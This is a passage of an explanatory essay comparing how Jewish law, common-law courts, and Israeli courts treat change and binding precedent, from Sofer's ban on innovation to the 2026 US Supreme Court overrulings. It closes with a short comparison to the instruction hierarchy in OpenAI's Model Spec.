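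Each side published a collection of legal opinions. Eliezer Liebermann, a Hebrew writer who favored reform, gathered rabbis' arguments for such changes in *Nogah ha-Tzedek* (1818). The Bet Din of Hamburg, the city's rabbinical court, replied with *Eleh divre ha-berit (These Are the Words of the Covenant)* (1819), for which it claimed the support of forty rabbis from Italy to Poland. The court forbade changing the customary order of prayer, reciting the prayers in any language but Hebrew, and playing an instrument in the synagogue on Sabbaths and festivals, even if the player was a gentile.

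The judges also listed what the Temple's founders had cut, and objected most that the new prayer book left out the ingathering of the exiles. That complaint was about belief as much as custom. Rabbis who suspected the founders of giving up the hope of redemption had a reason to refuse them changes they might have allowed others.

The court had to publish in German as well as Hebrew. Its Hebrew edition came out in May or June 1819, followed by a German edition in Hebrew letters. In September it issued a German edition in Latin letters because readers had asked for one. Key Documents infers that some of them could no longer read Hebrew, which was the reformers' main reason for praying in German.

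### Whether a congregation may pray in German

The reformers had an explicit source in the Mishnah, which lists the daily prayer and the Shema among the things that people may say in any language (Sotah 7:1, as translated in the Freehof Institute of Progressive Halakhah's *Prayer in Translation*). The Talmud adds that a person praying alone should not use Aramaic, because the angels who help carry his prayer to God do not deal with it, but a congregation may use any language (Sefaria, *Parashat Noah*). Karo's code gives a congregation the same freedom and directs a person praying alone to use Hebrew, though it also records other opinions.

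Liebermann relied on the Mishnah and pointed out that many Jews no longer knew Hebrew. Pelli (1971) describes the other arguments in *The Methodology Employed by the Hebrew Reformers in the First Reform Temple*. Aaron Chorin, a rabbi in Hungary, held that a person cannot pray with devotion unless he understands the words. Several writers gave examples of worshippers whose mispronounced Hebrew cursed God instead of praising him. M. I. Bresselau quoted the verse "Now is the time to act for God", which the rabbis of the Talmud had used to justify suspending even biblical laws in an emergency.

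The best-known reply came from Moses Sofer (1762–1839), the rabbi of Pressburg, Hungary (now Bratislava). In a responsum translated by the Freehof Institute of Progressive Halakhah, he argues that the Mishnah permits only occasional prayer in another language and does not let a congregation appoint a leader to pray in one regularly.

Sofer argues from history. According to Maimonides, the sages composed the set prayers after the Babylonian exile, when many Jews spoke a mixture of languages. The sages wrote them in Hebrew, although most people would have understood Aramaic better and the Torah reading was already given a translator. Sofer concludes that they chose Hebrew deliberately, because prayer had to make up for the lost Temple service, and that they weighed every letter. He writes that a man who recites their text without understanding all of it has still prayed properly, but that no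 translation can convey what they intended. He adds that people who don't understand the words can learn what they mean, and that anyone who addresses a king uses the king's language.

*The Language of Prayers*, a responsum by the American Reform rabbis of the CCAR, claims that Sofer could find no better argument than the depth of the Hebrew. This is unfair, because he also distinguishes occasional from regular prayer. But the Mishnah does not make that distinction, and both the Talmud and Karo give a congregation more freedom than an individual, which is close to the opposite of what Sofer needs. His historical account also helps the reformers somewhat. Maimonides says the sages fixed the text of the prayers so that people who spoke no language well could pray as fluently as anyone else, and the reformers could claim the same purpose.

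Sofer's distinction nevertheless became standard among Orthodox decisors. Yeshivat Har Etzion reports that both Kagan and Epstein cite him, and that Kagan permits prayer in the vernacular temporarily but not permanently. In 1954 Yehiel Yaakov Weinberg, another leading decisor, objected even to adding psalms in English to the service.

### Arguments for the organ

The reformers defended the organ with methods that earlier decisors had used. Liebermann argued that the sages banned instruments on the Sabbath because the player might repair one, and that Jews of his day did not know how to repair an organ. The tosafists had made much the same argument to excuse dancing on festivals. Liebermann also cited a synagogue in Prague that used an organ on Sabbath eve. Jacob Recanate, one of the rabbis on his side, answered the charge of copying churches by pointing out that synagogues already burned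 wax candles, just as churches do.

Pelli observes that arguing from precedent is a conservative way to defend reform, because it gives nobody the power to change an established practice. But the reformers Liebermann and Bresselau also argued, more radically, that every custom belongs to its own time and place, and Bresselau applied this even to customs a thousand years old. Against that argument, rabbis who defeated one proposal would still have to defend every other custom in turn, unless they had a general rule against change.

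### A rule about grain

Sofer found his rule in a line about grain in the Mishnah (Orlah 3:9): "The new is forbidden by the Torah in every place." The Torah forbids eating from the new harvest until the priests have brought an offering from it during Passover, and the Mishnah applies this outside the Land of Israel too. JTS, the Conservative seminary in New York, explains that the grain counts as "old" after the offering. The Hebrew word *hadash* means both the new grain and anything else new. Sofer quoted the line against innovations in Judaism, and Washofsky calls this use of it a pun.

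The pun fails as a legal proof because a law about grain does not cover sermons or organs, and even the grain is forbidden only for a time. Sofer also accepted some new practices that the slogan, taken literally, would forbid. In a sermon quoted by the Holocaust Memorial Center in Budapest, he teaches that God authorized the sages of every generation to introduce new customs as a fence around the laws, and that nobody may abolish these customs once they have taken root.

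The policy behind the slogan is easier to defend. Sofer, in *Responsa Hatam Sofer*, writes that no single scholar may permit what even a minor custom forbids, however great he is and however sound his argument. If he publishes his ruling today, someone else will publish another tomorrow with weaker reasons, until people permit what the Torah itself forbids. Sofer fears what others will do with the example, even if the first scholar is right, and without a high court nobody could stop them.

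This leaves much less room for dissent than Asher ben Yehiel allowed a judge with convincing proofs. It also restricts only lenient departures. When Sofer himself departed from Karo, partly because of a corrupt text, he ruled more strictly.

Sources disagree about how widely he meant the slogan to apply. Virtual Judaica gives the usual reading, that an innovation is strictly forbidden because it is new, even if it is legally unimportant. YUTorah's *Chatam Sofer on the Meaning of "Chadash Assur Min HaTorah"* (2016), a lecture on his letter to Tzvi Hirsch Chajes, presents him as opposing new permissive rulings "in certain environments". Some followers drew legal conclusions from the pun. In a passage reprinted with Silber's *The Emergence of UltraOrthodoxy*, Moshe Stern, a twentieth-century decisor in Brooklyn, calls the slogan a "witty remark" but concludes from it that the Torah prohibits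 the way of those who follow the spirit of the times.

### The bans of Michalovce

In 1865 Hillel Lichtenstein, who had studied under Sofer for five years, asked the rabbis of Hungary to sign a list of bans aimed at Orthodox rabbis who had allowed moderate changes in their synagogues. Too few signed, so in November he convened a conference in Michalovce, in what is now eastern Slovakia. According to Student's *Rav Hildesheimer's Response to Ultra-Orthodoxy*, twenty-four rabbis issued the list there as a judicial decision, and well over a hundred eventually signed it.

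Azriel Hildesheimer, the rabbi of Eisenstadt, answered them in 1866. He had studied under Jacob Ettlinger, earned a doctorate from a German university, and opened a Talmudic academy that also taught secular subjects. In his reply, which Student translates, he addresses the bans one at a time.

| What the rabbis at Michalovce forbade | Hildesheimer's answer |
|---|---|
| Preaching in a gentile language, or staying to listen | No legal authority forbids it. |
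| Praying in a synagogue whose reading platform is not in the center | The platform belongs in the center, but people may pray there. Most Sephardic synagogues have it on the west side. |
| Building a synagogue with a steeple | He agrees, but people may still enter. |
| Robes for the cantor and singers that resemble those of other religions | He agrees where the aim is imitation, but objects to extending the ban to every synagogue practice. |
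| A partition through which men can look at women | He agrees completely. |
| Hearing a choir, or entering a "choir synagogue", which they called a house of heresy | Nobody may enter if men and women sing together. A male choir that breaks no law is not heresy. |
| Holding a wedding in a synagogue | The *Shulhan Arukh* does not forbid it. |
| Changing any Jewish custom or synagogue practice | He agrees. |

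Other versions of the decision add a ban on teaching a son anything except Torah and a manual trade. According to these versions, the rabbis had kept it private because of a government decree, and a Jew must die rather than violate it.

The rule about choirs shows how far the opposition had hardened since 1819. The Hamburg Temple also had a choir, but the rabbis who condemned the Temple did not object to the choir. In a responsum of 1859, Hildesheimer wrote that he had often been surprised that Sofer did not oppose the choirs in Vienna, Prague and Pest. He supposed that Sofer knew he could not win. The rabbis at Michalovce told Jews to pray alone, even on Yom Kippur, rather than pray with a choir.

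Hildesheimer answered them with the law of decrees. A rabbi may forbid what the law permits only as a safeguard, he wrote, and only if most of the public can live by it. He took the second condition from the Talmud's discussion of gentile oil. He was willing to assume that people in the signatories' region could keep the bans. But only the high court can impose a safeguard on all Jews, so the bans had no force outside the signatories' communities. In his own region, he wrote, most people could not keep the bans, and they would do more harm than good.

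By treating the bans as decrees, he was denying that they were already law. Hayim Halberstam of Sanz, a Hasidic leader and respected decisor, had written the opposite beside his signature, that the code and the decisors forbade all these things. Halberstam added that "whoever changes has the lower hand", a phrase Sofer had used about prayer in 1819. It also comes from an unrelated part of the Mishnah (Bava Metzia 6:2), about a party who departs from the terms of a contract.

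Hildesheimer himself disliked innovation. He quoted Sofer's slogan even about male choirs that break no law, and wanted rabbis to prevent them if they could do so without starting a worse quarrel. Student concludes that Hildesheimer took the slogan as a general attitude rather than a prohibition. Hildesheimer also used the ban on changing customs against the signatories. Many of them were Hasidim who had replaced the Ashkenazi prayer rite with the one they called Sephardic, a switch Sofer had also forbidden. Apparently they did not regard this as the kind of change they were banning. In 1879 Hildesheimer dismissed their decision as "new laws created by an assembly in Michalowitz".

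Other rabbis who kept the law had accepted some of the practices on the list. Ettlinger preached in German. Samson Raphael Hirsch, the best-known Orthodox rabbi in Germany, wore clerical robes, held weddings in the synagogue and had a male choir. Chajes welcomed sermons in the language of the country and argued that Christians had learned choral singing from the Jerusalem Temple.

### What Sofer himself allowed

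Moses Schick, whom many considered Sofer's leading student, refused to sign Lichtenstein's list. Rabinowich (2007), in *Setting the Record Straight*, explains that Lichtenstein had claimed Sofer's authority for the ban on German sermons, and Schick would not attribute to Sofer something Sofer had not taught. According to Schick, Sofer discouraged German because it led people to secular books and then to laxity, but he never meant to stop a learned rabbi from using it to draw people back to the Torah.

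Sofer's conduct supports this. The rabbi he recommended for the town of Fürth in 1821 had mastered German. He hired a tutor to teach his sons and daughters German, including grammar, so that they could read newspapers and write letters. He also wrote approbations for several books in German.

*R. Moses Schick* (Leiman 1989) translates Schick's own account of a visit Sofer made to his community. Sofer asked for a printed Torah to preach from, but the only copy in Schick's house contained the translation and commentary of Moses Mendelssohn, the eighteenth-century philosopher of the Jewish Enlightenment. The people attending Sofer knew he would not use it, so they told him they could not find a copy. When Sofer learned the truth, he rebuked Schick, who said he had read the whole commentary and found no heresy in it. Sofer replied with a passage he considered heretical. Schick adds that Sofer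 had no objection to Wolf Heidenheim's German translation of the Torah, which shows that he objected to Mendelssohn as the translator rather than to the use of German.

Some of Sofer's late writings are harder to reconcile with Schick's account. In a responsum of 1839 he forbade people to learn Torah from a rabbi who read secular books and preached in a foreign language. In another he linked foreign languages to the eighteen decrees of the schools of Shammai and Hillel, and suggested that earlier Jews had deliberately distorted the languages they spoke because of those decrees. The historian Aaron Schreiber thinks that Sofer became stricter as Reform spread. Rabinowich finds no inconsistency, because he takes the strict statements to apply only to people whose piety Sofer doubted.

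Rabinowich calls Sofer a saint and is reluctant to find contradictions in his work, but his explanation fits the evidence about sermons. Schreiber's explanation does not easily account for Sofer's actions in 1836, when he approved a German book and also wrote a will warning his community against rabbis who preached in foreign languages. The responsum about the eighteen decrees is still a problem for Rabinowich's explanation, since a decree against foreign languages would bind the pious too.

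Sofer was also willing to change a ritual when health was at stake. In 1837 he allowed circumcisers in Vienna to draw blood from the wound without using their mouths. Some later opponents called this an emergency ruling for one city, but Rabinowich agrees with a scholar who finds no such limit in the text of the ruling.

### Whether the refusal of change was itself new

Silber argues that ultra-Orthodoxy, the movement that took up Sofer's slogan, is "as much a child of modernity and change" as its rivals. Jacob Katz and Moshe Samet had made a similar case about Orthodoxy in general. Earlier Jews mostly kept their customs because everyone around them did. The Orthodox knew that other Jews had given these customs up, so they had to decide to keep them. They gave the customs they defended more weight than the older law had.

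Defenders of the Orthodox rabbis can reply that the rabbis were enforcing old rules about custom and decree. Student's notes cite two such rules about custom. Hezekiah de Silva ruled that people may annul a custom only if all or most of those bound by it agree. Solomon Luria held that only someone whom a custom does not bind can annul it, so nobody can annul a custom that all Jews keep. Rabbis may also forbid permitted things as a safeguard, as even Hildesheimer conceded.

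The reply works well for the text of the prayers, which Jews everywhere kept in broadly the same form, but less well for the position of the synagogue platform. Isserles puts the platform in the center. Maimonides explains that this lets everyone hear, and Karo inferred from this that a congregation could place it elsewhere if circumstances required. Sofer gave the central position a stronger basis by comparing the platform to the altar in the Jerusalem Temple. Moses Feinstein later wrote that Sofer had no source for his view, and he applied the Hungarian ban on praying in synagogues without a central platform only to Reform synagogues.

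The reply fails for weddings. Some communities had never adopted the custom of holding them under the open sky, and under de Silva's rule a community that had adopted it could agree to give it up. The rabbis at Michalovce allowed for neither case. The law of custom also doesn't explain why a Jew must walk out of a sermon in German. Silber is therefore right about much of what the rabbis decided, even though they built on older law.

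The later approval of Torah schools for girls is a problem for both sides. The Mishnah (Sotah 3:4) records Rabbi Eliezer's harsh opposition to teaching a daughter Torah, and Karo's code discourages it (Yoreh De'ah 246:6). Yet in 1917 Sarah Schenirer, a seamstress, opened a school for Orthodox girls in Kraków, and Agudat Israel later supported the network that grew from it. Kagan argued that the old rule suited times when girls absorbed tradition from their parents. Because many girls were now learning to read and write the languages of the surrounding peoples, he thought it a great commandment to teach them the Bible and the ethical teachings of the sages.

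Orthodox leaders accepted these schools, so they did not oppose everything new. They also do not seem to have been enforcing only the written law, since they objected to a male choir, which no code forbids. Kagan's reasons, that conditions had changed and that the young might otherwise be lost, were close to those Bresselau had given in Hamburg. But the schools taught girls to keep the law as it stood, while the Temple's founders had removed the ingathering of the exiles from the prayers.

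## Overruling in common-law courts compared with Jewish law

Moses Sofer feared that if one scholar relaxed a custom, nobody could stop the next from going too far. In England and the United States, a highest court can stop a judge who goes too far, but judges there have had to settle how strictly that court must follow its own past decisions.

### How stare decisis works

The common law, which began in England and spread to other English-speaking countries, consists largely of judges' decisions. Washofsky contrasts it with the code-based systems of continental Europe, where a past ruling guides a judge but does not bind him. Stare decisis, the common-law doctrine that courts stand by decided cases, has two forms. Under vertical precedent, a lower court must follow the courts above it even if it thinks they were wrong. Under horizontal precedent, a court follows its own earlier decisions.

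A decision binds later judges only in its holding, the rule that the court needed to reach its result. Anything else in the opinion is dictum, which later judges may weigh or ignore. Suppose thieves steal goods that a man was keeping for someone else, and an appeal court orders him to pay for them because he left his door unlocked. The judges remark that he would also have had to pay if he had gone on a journey. The holding covers unlocked doors, but the remark about journeys is dictum because the man had stayed at home.

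A later judge who dislikes the holding can sometimes distinguish the case by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts, such as that this time a burglar had a copy of the key. The old rule then remains law but does not apply to the new case. If his court has the power, he can instead overrule the decision, declaring that it is no longer law. A trial judge may distinguish a higher court's decision but may not overrule it.

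Isaac ben Sheshet distinguished his precedents in the marriage case from Tunis much as a common-law judge would. But Jewish law has had no vertical precedent since the Sanhedrin ended, and on the usual reading of Rava's instruction to his students, it has no horizontal precedent either.

Washofsky argues that every successful legal system must respect past decisions, because otherwise it would hardly be a system of law. He thinks it also needs ways to depart from them, so that judges can tell the law apart from their predecessors' mistakes about it.

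### How the House of Lords freed itself

Until 2009 the highest court in Britain was a group of judges in the House of Lords. In *London Tramways v London County Council* (1898) they held that the House had to follow its own past decisions. After that, as ICLR's *Can the Supreme Court depart from its previous decisions?* explains, only Parliament could change a rule the House had laid down. The practice may be older than the case, since *The Passing of the Doctrine of Stare Decisis*, a case note from 1967, gives its length as eighty-five years, which would put its start in the early 1880s.

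Such a strict rule is workable if a legislature can correct the court's mistakes. Jewish law has no such legislature, so the same rule would have made every mistake permanent.

On July 26, 1966, before the day's judgments, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, read out an announcement known as the Practice Statement (House of Lords, 1966). In it, the judges call precedent an indispensable foundation for deciding what the law is, because it gives people some certainty in their affairs. But they say that following it too rigidly can cause injustice in a particular case and hold back the law's development. They would therefore treat the House's earlier decisions as "normally binding" but depart from one "when it appears right to do so".

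According to Hansard (1966), the record of Parliament's proceedings, the judges said they would bear in mind the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. They also said that the change did not affect precedent in any other court. According to a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Legal Precedent Rule Relaxed*, a spokesman gave the example of an earlier decision that reflected outdated conditions, and said that the change would bring Britain into line with other Commonwealth countries.

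If the House's decisions bound it, so did its 1898 decision, and it is not obvious how the judges could depart from it. They did so without deciding a case, by treating the rule as a practice that the House could alter. According to the case note, this power came from the basic structure of the House when it met as a court.

On Karo's account, the Talmud's finality also rests on a rule that its followers accepted. But the Law Lords, as the British judges were called, could drop their rule in one morning because a few of them spoke for the whole institution, whereas nobody can speak for all Jews in that way.

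British judges have used their freedom cautiously. The UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, cites Lord Wilberforce's 1977 explanation of the limits of the Practice Statement, in which he stressed consistency in the law. Reed, in *Departing from Precedent*, notes that the Statement applies equally in the new court. Applicants for permission to appeal to the Supreme Court must say whether they will ask it to depart from one of its own decisions.

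### What the US Supreme Court said in *Dobbs*

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), ending the constitutional right to abortion. In the majority opinion, Justice Samuel Alito set out the reasons for following precedent. The rabbinical judge Yitzhak Grossman starts his comparison with Jewish law in *Vice Precedent* (2022) by quoting these reasons.

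Alito writes that following precedent protects people who have relied on a decision, avoids the cost of endless relitigation, treats like cases alike, and supports the integrity of the courts. It also restrains judges' arrogance by reminding them that others have struggled with the same questions. But he argues that the Constitution is so hard to amend that the country is usually stuck with a mistaken reading unless the Court corrects it, so in constitutional cases the Court cares more that a matter is "settled right".

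Maimonides likewise gives later high courts the most freedom to overrule earlier interpretations of the Torah, a text even harder to amend than a constitution. But he makes decrees harder to undo, whereas Congress can repeal a statute by an ordinary vote.

Alito weighed five factors before overruling *Roe* and *Casey*: the nature of their error, the quality of their reasoning, whether judges could apply their rules consistently, how far the decisions had distorted other areas of law, and whether people had relied on them in a concrete way. On reliance, he argued that courts know how to assess the plans people make around contracts and property, but are badly placed to judge how a right to abortion has affected women's lives in general. He also cited the concession in *Casey* that people could adjust their reproductive plans almost at once if states banned abortion.

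Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan answered in a joint dissent that this definition of reliance was too narrow. They wrote that for half a century women had made decisions about education, work and relationships knowing that they could end a pregnancy if contraception failed. In their view, the Court's earlier decisions had never limited reliance to commercial dealings.

If only contracts and property count, as in Alito's version, a precedent that protects a personal right will rarely have reliance in its favor, however many people have built their lives on it. If general expectations count, nearly every old and well-known precedent will have reliance in its favor, including those that the Court was right to abandon. Alito's version is easier for judges to apply, but it can exclude serious losses because they are hard to prove.

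### The overrulings of June 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled two more precedents on consecutive days in 2026, each by six votes to three. The first case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed the president to dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and the other remaining Democratic commissioner because they did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Court had upheld the same protection, reasoning that the commission's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative".

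On June 29 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the protection was unconstitutional and that the Court overruled *Humphrey's* "if anything more is left" of it. He found that the precedent's reasoning was weak, that it conflicted with the Court's other decisions, and that nobody knew how to apply it. Lower-court judges and the parties had offered several competing accounts of which agencies it protected. The Court had followed it only once, in 1958.

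Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's* when it created independent agencies. Roberts replied that Congress had used the decision to take power for itself, and that one branch of government cannot gain another's powers by holding them for a long time. Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that ordinary Americans and regulated firms had also relied on the agencies' independence. Roberts answered that the public's most important reliance was on the liberties the Constitution promises. But anyone who thinks a constitutional precedent is wrong can say that the public was relying on the correct reading, so by this reasoning reliance would never protect a precedent that the majority considers wrong.

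Critics of the result also attacked the Court's treatment of precedent. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) calls that treatment "grossly misleading", and *A President Unbound* finds that the Court gave stare decisis little or no weight.

The next day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). Federal law limited how much a political party could spend in coordination with its own candidates, so that donors could not use the party to get around the limits on contributions to a candidate. The Court had upheld the spending limits in 2001 in *Colorado II*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that later decisions had removed all three grounds for that ruling. Outside groups had benefited from the old rule because it weakened the parties, but he did not consider an unfair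 advantage a reliance interest that could justify keeping the rule.

Kagan objected in dissent that the Court used to require a "special justification" for overruling a precedent, beyond a belief that it was wrong. She thought the majority had mostly explained why it would have voted differently in 2001, and she noted that it drew heavily on Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent from that year. Kavanaugh treated "special justification" as a broad term for the inquiry he had already made.

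| Decision | What it overruled | What the majority weighed |
|---|---|---|
| *Dobbs* (2022) | *Roe* (1973) and *Casey* (1992) | Nature of the error, quality of reasoning, workability, effect on other law, concrete reliance |
| *Slaughter* (June 29, 2026) | *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) | Quality of reasoning, consistency with other decisions, workability, reliance |
| *National Republican Senatorial Committee* (June 30, 2026) | *Colorado II* (2001) | How egregious the error was, its legal and practical effects, reliance |

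Although the lists overlap, a survey by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found it difficult to predict when the Court will overrule a decision, partly because the Court has never given a complete list of factors or explained how it weighs them.

Overruling is still rare. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* counts 21 rulings that overturned precedents among the 1,471 from the 2005 to 2024 terms, or 1.4 percent. The precedents overturned in that period were about 38 years old on average, while *Humphrey's* had stood for 91 years. However, the percentage is a poor measure of how secure a challenged precedent is, since in most cases the litigants do not ask the Court to overrule anything.

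Roberts and Kavanaugh each claimed that the precedent before him had already lost almost all its force. Judah Nesi'ah's court made a similar claim about the ban on gentile oil, and could not have lifted the ban without it. The American justices had the votes to overrule anyway, so their claim mainly made the change look smaller.

### Three Jewish rules against reopening a ruling

Grossman compares Alito's reasons with three rules that require a Jewish authority to defer to an earlier decision, sometimes even one he thinks was wrong. These rules protect what someone has already decided or done but leave later judges free to decide new cases differently, so none of them is a general doctrine of precedent.

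Medieval authorities gave three reasons for the rule that a sage may not permit what a colleague has forbidden. Some held that the first ruling creates a prohibition in the object itself, which a second ruling cannot remove. Others wanted to protect the first sage's honor, and still others feared that there would seem to be two Torahs if one scholar permitted what another forbade.

Whether a second sage may forbid what the first permitted depends on the reason for the rule. Shabbetai ha-Kohen, a seventeenth-century commentator on the *Shulhan Arukh*, noted that the second sage may do so if the reason is that a ruling attaches a prohibition to the object, because a permission attaches nothing. The other two reasons seem to bar him, since a stricter ruling can embarrass the first sage or divide the Torah as easily as a more lenient one. The reasons should also give different answers if the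 first sage does not mind being contradicted, because he can waive his own honor but his consent cannot lift a prohibition from a piece of meat.

For civil cases, the Talmud says that one court does not examine another (Bava Batra 138b). In context this looks like a description of how courts behave, and some later authorities read it that way, but most of the early authorities who cite it seem to take it as an instruction not to review what another court has done. Some explain that a second hearing would insult the first court, and others that nobody can force a litigant to fight the same case twice.

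If the rule against a second court reviewing a finished lawsuit protects litigants from repeated suits, the two parties can presumably agree to waive it, but their agreement makes no difference if the rule protects the first court. Hayyim Palaggi, a nineteenth-century rabbi in Izmir, read the rule more weakly, as a presumption that the first court was right, so that a second court that does review the case and finds a mistake may overturn the ruling.

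The rule leaves little room for an appeal court. Washofsky notes that the British authorities requested the rabbinical court of appeal established in Palestine in 1921, and that scholars generally regard it as an innovation. Simcha Assaf defended the court with historical examples of appeals, and Benzion Uziel defended it with what Washofsky calls a creative argument from the legal sources.

Grossman's last rule comes from the law of divorce. The Talmud (Gittin 5b) indicates that judges may not introduce a new strictness about bills of divorce, because people would then doubt the bills that earlier courts had issued without it. Some authorities confine the rule to divorce, where a new strictness would cast doubt on the children of women who had remarried. Many others apply it to other areas of law. Israel Isserlein used it in the fifteenth century against stricter standards for eruvs, and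 Moses Feinstein used it in the twentieth when he discussed checking produce for insects.

This is the closest Jewish law comes to protecting reliance, and it is also an argument against always taking the stricter side. But it protects people's reputations more than their plans. A judge who applies it asks what a new rule would imply about the dead and about children already born, whereas a common-law judge asks what people will lose from now on. The Law Lords' concern about settled contracts and property falls somewhere in between, because it also concerns past acts.

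Most of Alito's other reasons also have counterparts in Jewish law. The protection against repeated lawsuits matches his concern about relitigation, the fear of two Torahs matches his wish for evenhanded treatment, and respect for a sage's honor partly corresponds to judicial humility. The only Jewish reason with no equivalent in his list is the idea that a ruling changes the object itself.

### The divorce in Safed

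In 2007 a motorcycle accident left a young Israeli father in a coma. His wife, who had married him in 2002, visited him regularly, but his condition did not change. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Halachic tools to free ‘agunot’*, she filed for divorce in the rabbinical court in Safed in 2012. The court appointed a guardian for the husband, and the judges went to see him in hospital before ruling that they could not free her from the marriage. She appealed to the Supreme Rabbinical Court, Israel's rabbinical court of appeal, and Chief Rabbi Yitzhak Yosef sent the case back.

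The difficulty was that a man in a coma cannot willingly give his wife a get, the bill of divorce (Library of Congress, *Releasing Israeli Agunot from the Chains of Marriage*, 2017).

On March 13, 2014, the Safed court, headed by Uriel Lavi, gave the get on the husband's behalf. Jachter's *The Tzefat Get of 5774* describes the 93-page ruling, which the husband's family and his attorney approved. The ruling rests on the principle that one person may confer a benefit on another in his absence (Ketubot 11a). The court reasoned that the man would have wanted to release his wife if he had been able to say so, according to a report reposted in Chaptzem's *Get for woman with comatose husband raises rabbis' fury* (2014). The ruling could serve as a precedent, according to JTA's *Israeli religious court grants divorce to woman with comatose husband* (2014).

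The usual objection is that the principle suits a wife's case better than a husband's. Hebrew Union College's *The Get from Safed* points out that under Torah law a husband can divorce his wife without her consent, so a court can more easily accept a get for a wife who is not competent. The husband, however, is the one who acts, and the law requires his own consent. It is also hard to say that a man benefits from losing his wife, unless his concern for her counts as an interest of his own. The family's approval is some evidence that it did count.

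The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's legal battle over tragic divorce case* reports that Yosef thought the Safed judges had ruled incorrectly. In November 2016 the Supreme Rabbinical Court announced that a panel of eleven judges would review the divorce. According to JTA, the appeal came from a person with no connection to the couple. The Jerusalem Post called the large panel unprecedented.

Whether Jewish law allowed this review depends on the reasons behind the finality rules. Yosef could forbid what Lavi had permitted if a sage's permission attaches nothing to the thing permitted, but not if the rule protects a colleague's honor or the unity of the Torah. On either explanation, the rule that courts do not examine one another's rulings counts against him, because the wife had not asked for a second hearing and the Safed judges had not invited one. But that rule applies to lawsuits about money.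 A divorce determines whom other people may marry, so outsiders have more of a stake in it than in a debt. On Palaggi's reading, the panel could also have reversed the ruling once it found a mistake, and Yosef's side could argue that a get without the husband's consent is an error in explicit law, to which none of this deference applies.

The ban on new strictness does not quite fit either, because the Safed court had introduced a leniency and its opponents wanted to enforce an old requirement. A ban attributed to Rabbenu Tam against casting doubt on a get after the wife has received it fits better. In *Question about the controversy over the “Safed Get”*, a reader asked Abraham whether Yosef's meeting of judges was proper and raised a ban of Rabbenu Tam as an objection. If a later court could undo a get, it would endanger the status of any child the woman had with a second husband. This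 concern is strong even if the first court was wrong, but it cannot make an invalid get valid.

The woman took the dispute to Israel's Supreme Court, which reviews the acts of public bodies when it sits as the High Court of Justice. The court issued an injunction in January 2017, as JTA reported, and ruled for her on March 30. According to The Forward's *Israel’s Supreme Court Upholds Woman’s Divorce From Comatose Husband*, the judges unanimously found it unacceptable that anyone could retroactively annul a divorce that a rabbinical court had given. The Jewish Chronicle's *Court backs get for woman in ground-breaking ruling* reports the court's holding that the Supreme Rabbinical Court had no authority to annul the divorce.

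On this account the justices decided who may reopen the question of whether a court can give a get for a man in a coma, and did not have to answer the question itself. Their ruling protected the woman much as the old rule against one court examining another's decisions would have. It could not persuade a rabbi who thought the get invalid under Jewish law, and he might still refuse to marry her to someone else.

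### Precedent in the Israeli courts

The Supreme Court usually does not intervene in rabbinical judgments. In an opinion in Versa's *Rabbinical Courts*, Justice Alex Stein writes that it does so only in narrow cases, such as when a rabbinical court exceeds its powers or makes an error of law that is plain on the face of its judgment. A mistaken reading of Jewish law is not normally grounds for intervention.

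A month before the Safed decision, the Court let two rabbinical courts use a measure, devised by Rabbenu Tam, that lets a community shun a husband who ignores a court's order to divorce. Two husbands had petitioned against the shunning, arguing that no Israeli statute authorized it. The Library of Congress reports that the majority rejected their petitions because the rabbinical courts had only recommended the shunning, and that two justices dissented on constitutional grounds.

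Israel's civil courts follow the common-law pattern. Under Section 20 of *Basic Law: The Judiciary* (1984), a ruling by any court guides the courts below it, and a Supreme Court ruling binds every court except the Supreme Court itself. The Supreme Court may therefore depart from its own precedents, which is roughly the position the House of Lords adopted in 1966. Menachem Elon denied that Jewish law gives a single case such binding force, but his own majority opinions on the Supreme Court bound the lower courts in this way.

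In Israel, Jewish law ranks below precedent. Under the Foundations of Law Act of 1980, which Friedell (2009) quotes in *Some Observations About Jewish Law in Israel's Supreme Court*, a judge turns to the principles of "freedom, justice, equity and peace of Israel's heritage" only if he finds no answer in statute, in case law or by analogy. Elon wanted judges to consult Jewish law more often than the Act suggests, for example when a statute is ambiguous or uses a general term such as negligence. Aharon Barak, later the Court's president, held that judges should turn to the heritage only when the other sources gave no answer.

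Friedell sees another problem with citing Jewish law in a civil court. Judges often cite foreign decisions to show that they are not simply imposing their own preferences. He argues that Jewish law serves this purpose badly because it offers so many conflicting rulings that a judge can often find a source for the result he already prefers.

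## How far past decisions bind in rules for AI behavior

Jewish law has no legislature to repeal a rule, but a company can rewrite the rules for its own AI models whenever it likes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both documents are behavior specifications, written statements of how a company wants its models to behave, and each company uses its own in training.

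The relevant past decisions are the company's choices in earlier versions of the rules and the model's judgments in earlier conversations about how the rules apply.

### Who writes the rules and which text prevails

OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets its limits, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Developers, the businesses and programmers who build applications on OpenAI's models, direct their applications within those limits. Users direct the model's work within whatever room is left. OpenAI has collected public suggestions and used some of them, but it alone decides what goes into the text.

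In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks every instruction by its authority.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | How someone can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody can do so in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | OpenAI can, through a system message |
| Developer | Developers, or defaults in the Spec | OpenAI can, and developers can explicitly replace the defaults |
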